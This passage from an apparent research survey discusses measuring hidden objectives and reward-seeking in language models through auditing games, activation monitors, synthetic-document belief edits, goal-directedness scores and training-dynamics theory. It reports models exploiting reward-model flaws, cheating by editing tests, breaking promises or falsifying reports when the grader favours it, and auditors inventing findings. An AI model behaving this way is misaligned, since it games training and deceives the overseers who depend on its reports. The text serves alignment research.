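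All of this would test only discrimination and locating. To test interpretation, the experimenters could include agents whose goal, such as staying away from the clock, they keep secret from the people doing the measuring. A method that only chooses between "corner" and "cheese" would mislabel these agents. To pass, the people measuring would have to notice that neither label fits and predict where the agents will go on a new board. The parentheses experiment is only modestly encouraging about this. The incorrect strings that best separated the two rules had patterns that people could describe. Some correct strings separated them about as well, but Wang and Murfet found those harder to interpret and left them out of the new training data.

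## Looking for objectives in language models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe a test that Anthropic ran in 2025. They trained a language model to have an undesirable objective, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model. Nobody measured the model's geometry during the test.

Marks and colleagues trained a language model with the objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly, even where the ratings are mistaken. They made up 52 flaws that reward models supposedly have, such as giving recipes higher ratings for including chocolate, and trained the model on synthetic documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws. The model also exploited the flaws it hadn't been trained to exploit, which is the best reason to call this an objective, since a set of separate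 habits would have covered only the flaws used in that training.

Three of the four teams found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts meant to provoke revealing behavior, and searches through the training data. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. It is hard to say how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the data included the documents about the flaws. No such documents would exist for a goal that formed by accident.

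Later work has automated audits. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to question models whose instructions gave them hidden behaviors. Under the first reward schemes, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. It did better when a judge compared two audits of the same model, and when training included models without hidden behaviors, which kept false alarms low. Its overall score then matched that of the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Rosu and Wang also cite AuditBench, a benchmark on which developers' auditing systems largely failed against models hardened to resist them. If questioning fails on such models, a measurement of the weights would be more valuable, but it would also have to avoid false alarms.

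### Representations of the grader

Some of the 2026 work on goals inside language models concerns the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) summarizes two findings from Anthropic. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish environments where cheating was easier from those where it was harder, and the distinction grew over training. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward.

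Like the result for the maze network's cheese channels, the steering result shows that the model uses the representation, but it is weaker evidence of a goal. A model whose only goal was to help its users might also do worse in training if it lost track of how the grader would check its work. In the maze, Mini and colleagues wrote a new position into the network and the mouse went there. The equivalent test would give a language model a new belief about what the grader rewards and check whether the model starts doing that.

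### Performance relative to capability

Behavioral tests have a different problem, which is that a model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try. Maximum entropy goal-directedness does not separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's capabilities toward a given goal, and compare a model's performance with what those capabilities should allow:

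GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀])

Here R_π is the model's return on the task, R_π₀ is the return from random actions, and R_π* is the return the model would get if it made full use of its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means no better than chance.

Suppose a model must build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm tall (the numbers are invented). Random towers average 16 cm. If the model measures blocks well enough to average 17.6 cm but its towers average only 17 cm, it has gained 1 cm over random out of a possible 1.6 cm, so its score is about 0.63. A model that measures perfectly could average 18 cm, so the same 17 cm towers would give it a score of only 0.5.

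Everitt and colleagues ran tasks like this in Blocksworld, a simulated table of three to five blocks. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a 9 cm block, the standard deviation is 0.9 cm, and averaging nine readings reduces it to 0.3 cm. To estimate capability, they asked each model only to find a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest.

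Most of the eight models, all available in spring 2025, fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, and started building anyway. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness score reflects something stable about each model. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower but no better than other models when it also had to choose which towers to build, which lowered its score.

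The Gemini models that Everitt and colleagues checked usually did better when led through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, so longer conversations did not explain most of the shortfall. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. They suggest that training may have given models background objectives, such as finishing quickly, that compete with the goal in the prompt. Their score measures pursuit of the stated goal, so it cannot identify a competing one. Susceptibilities might help by showing which components respond differently to the same measuring step when it is part of a larger task, but explaining the difference would take further work.

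### Giving a model new beliefs about its grader

During training, a model that does what its developers intend behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark and colleagues distinguish the two by changing what the model believes. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards.

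The researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, written as if some claim were true. The documents describe what the grader or another authority prefers, but never how AI models respond, so the model has no behavior to copy. They did not state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognize this as a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

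Changing one belief at a time did not work. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership must endorse European law, and adopted the style. So Højmark and colleagues gave each model two opposed beliefs. One copy learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and another copy learns the reverse. If R is the rate of double quotes, the measure is

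Δ = logit R(grader wants double, users want single) − logit R(grader wants single, users want double)

where logit R is the logarithm of R/(1 − R). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The other authorities were OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law.

To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The measure identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favored the grader and training had moved this version toward users.

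They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until the models cheated by editing the tests. The one based on gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents did not mention cheating, so these models had learned something broader than how to edit test files.

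### Reward-seeking over one training run

The main experiment used four saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that developed capabilities without any safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. The gaps between the other authorities stayed small.

In another test, the documents put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for the task. The percentages are how often it broke the promise.

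| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Changing the late model's beliefs multiplied its odds of breaking the promise by about 68, compared with about 2 for the early model. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

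Later copies might simply absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so have more chances to remember them. The small gaps between users, leadership and European law don't rule this out, even though better memory should affect all the authorities. A model with no preference between users and European law would show a gap near zero even if it remembered both sets of documents perfectly, whereas better memory could amplify a preference for the grader that was there from the start. Højmark and colleagues examined memory, reasoning length and several other explanations separately, and found that none adequately accounted for the rise.

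Still, their result comes from a single training run, and the rise was clear on only some of the tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong author vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect and did not find it. vigji used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. The models may really differ, or the method may have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

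The method comes close to Kenton and colleagues' causal definition of an agent, because it tests what the model would do if its actions had different consequences. It does not show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

### Why reward-seeking might spread

Researchers have begun to model how reinforcement learning makes a trait like this more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, from November 2026, borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the simplest case, the equation reduces to

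rate of change of a trait ∝ Cov(reward, trait)

with the covariance taken over the model's attempts at its tasks. Suppose half of the attempts involve reasoning about the grader, and these succeed 70% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. If only 1% of the attempts involve such reasoning, the covariance is about 0.002, so the trait spreads about 25 times more slowly at first. In a toy simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a trait could spread without affecting the reward at all, as long as it tended to accompany good actions. A trait that no attempt displayed could not spread.

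In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations set out a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues argue that such measurements give researchers a shared way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

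An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, each attempt uses either reward-seeking or a skill specific to its environment. Both improve with use, and some of the improvement carries over to similar environments. As the number of environments grows, a strategy that transfers well gets practice from all of them. In the simulations, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still become dominant if there were enough environments. This assumes that reward-seeking gives an average advantage in skill and transfers at least as well as the specific skills do, which nobody had yet measured.

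A commenter on *Physics of RL* objected that its model leaves out the difficulty of learning a skill. Singular learning theory has a candidate measure of that difficulty, the learning coefficient λ. Suppose each environment-specific skill adds 2 to λ, while reward-seeking adds 30 once and then 0.5 per environment to work out what that environment's grader rewards (again with invented numbers). The two approaches are equally complex at 20 environments. At 50, the separate skills add 100 and reward-seeking adds 55, so if both earn the same reward, the free energy formula favors reward-seeking. Singular learning theory can therefore make the same prediction about varied training as *Physics of RL*, for a different reason.

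Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise calls reward-seeking a simple goal. But "do what the developers intend" is also a strategy that a model can learn once and apply everywhere, so complexity alone may not favor pleasing the grader over following the developers. Regret can favor pleasing the grader, because if the grader's mistakes lower an honest model's reward even slightly in each episode, that loss eventually outweighs any advantage the model has in λ.

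In the gridworld of Elliott and colleagues, varied training penalized the corner-seeking mouse whenever the cheese was outside the corner, and training moved on to a policy with lower regret and higher complexity. More varied training does not penalize a reward-seeking model, because the model can adapt to each new grader and earn full reward. To penalize it, the developers would need a grader that can detect when the model is only trying to please the grader.

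The Price equation and the susceptibility formula are both covariances, but the first is taken across attempts by one network with fixed weights, and the second across many possible settings of the weights. The Price equation describes what training will favor next, given what the model already tries. The free energy formula describes where a Bayesian learner would end up, even if that involves a strategy the current model never tries.

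To distinguish the two accounts, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same varied tasks, after first teaching one copy to reason about its grader occasionally. On the selection account, that copy should become a reward-seeker much sooner, and the other might never become one. On the free energy account, both copies should reach the same solution if training continues long enough. Researchers could also estimate λ during training. If reward-seeking replaces many separate skills, λ should fall while reward stays level, whereas in the gridworld λ rose as regret fell. If the model adds reward-seeking to those skills, λ should rise.

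### Models with known objectives as test cases

The surveys of Pythia could not show whether susceptibilities miss goals, because Pythia had no known goal to detect. The three versions of gpt-oss-120b are much better test cases. They share an architecture and a training recipe but please different authorities, much as some of the mice seek the cheese and others the clock.

Fine-tuning on opposed documents is also closely related to a susceptibility, since it shifts the training data and records how behavior responds. Let L_A be the loss on documents in which the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones, and L_B the loss on documents with the preferences reversed. As the observable φ, take the log-odds that the model writes double quotes. The difference between the two susceptibilities is then

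χ_A − χ_B = −Cov(φ, L_A − L_B)

This follows directly from the covariance formula but does not come from a published source. The response should be positive for the grader-pleasing model and negative for the user-pleasing one. Letting only one component's weights vary at a time would reveal which parts of the network contribute to the response, which the behavioral method cannot show.

The prediction could easily fail. Højmark and colleagues trained each copy on about 20 million tokens of documents, far from a small shift. Weights sampled close to the original ones might fit the documents' wording slightly better without giving the model any new belief, and φ would then barely change. Sampling is also difficult in large models, as the trouble with Pythia-1B showed, so starting with smaller models trained by the same recipe would be sensible.

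To test whether susceptibilities can locate a tendency, researchers need to already know where it is. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that could provide such a test case. When a monitor detects cheating during training, the method confines the resulting updates to a designated set of weights, which is removed afterward. In small models, this could prevent cheating, including kinds that the monitor had missed. Before removing the weights, researchers could give the model to people who don't know which weights were designated. Those people would shift the data toward tasks where cheating and honest work lead to different answers, then look for the set of weights that responds most. The model should also contain a decoy set of the same size, trained on something harmless, because any separately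 trained set might stand out. Even a successful test would not show whether susceptibilities can locate a tendency that training has spread through the whole network.

Olmo 3 could serve as a control. If susceptibilities changed in the same way over its training as over o3's, the changes would probably reflect a general effect of reinforcement learning. The copies of o3 are the most realistic test, because their reward-seeking developed without anyone deliberately instilling it. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the versions they trained themselves, by contrast, learned mostly surface patterns. But outside researchers would need OpenAI's cooperation to measure the copies of o3.
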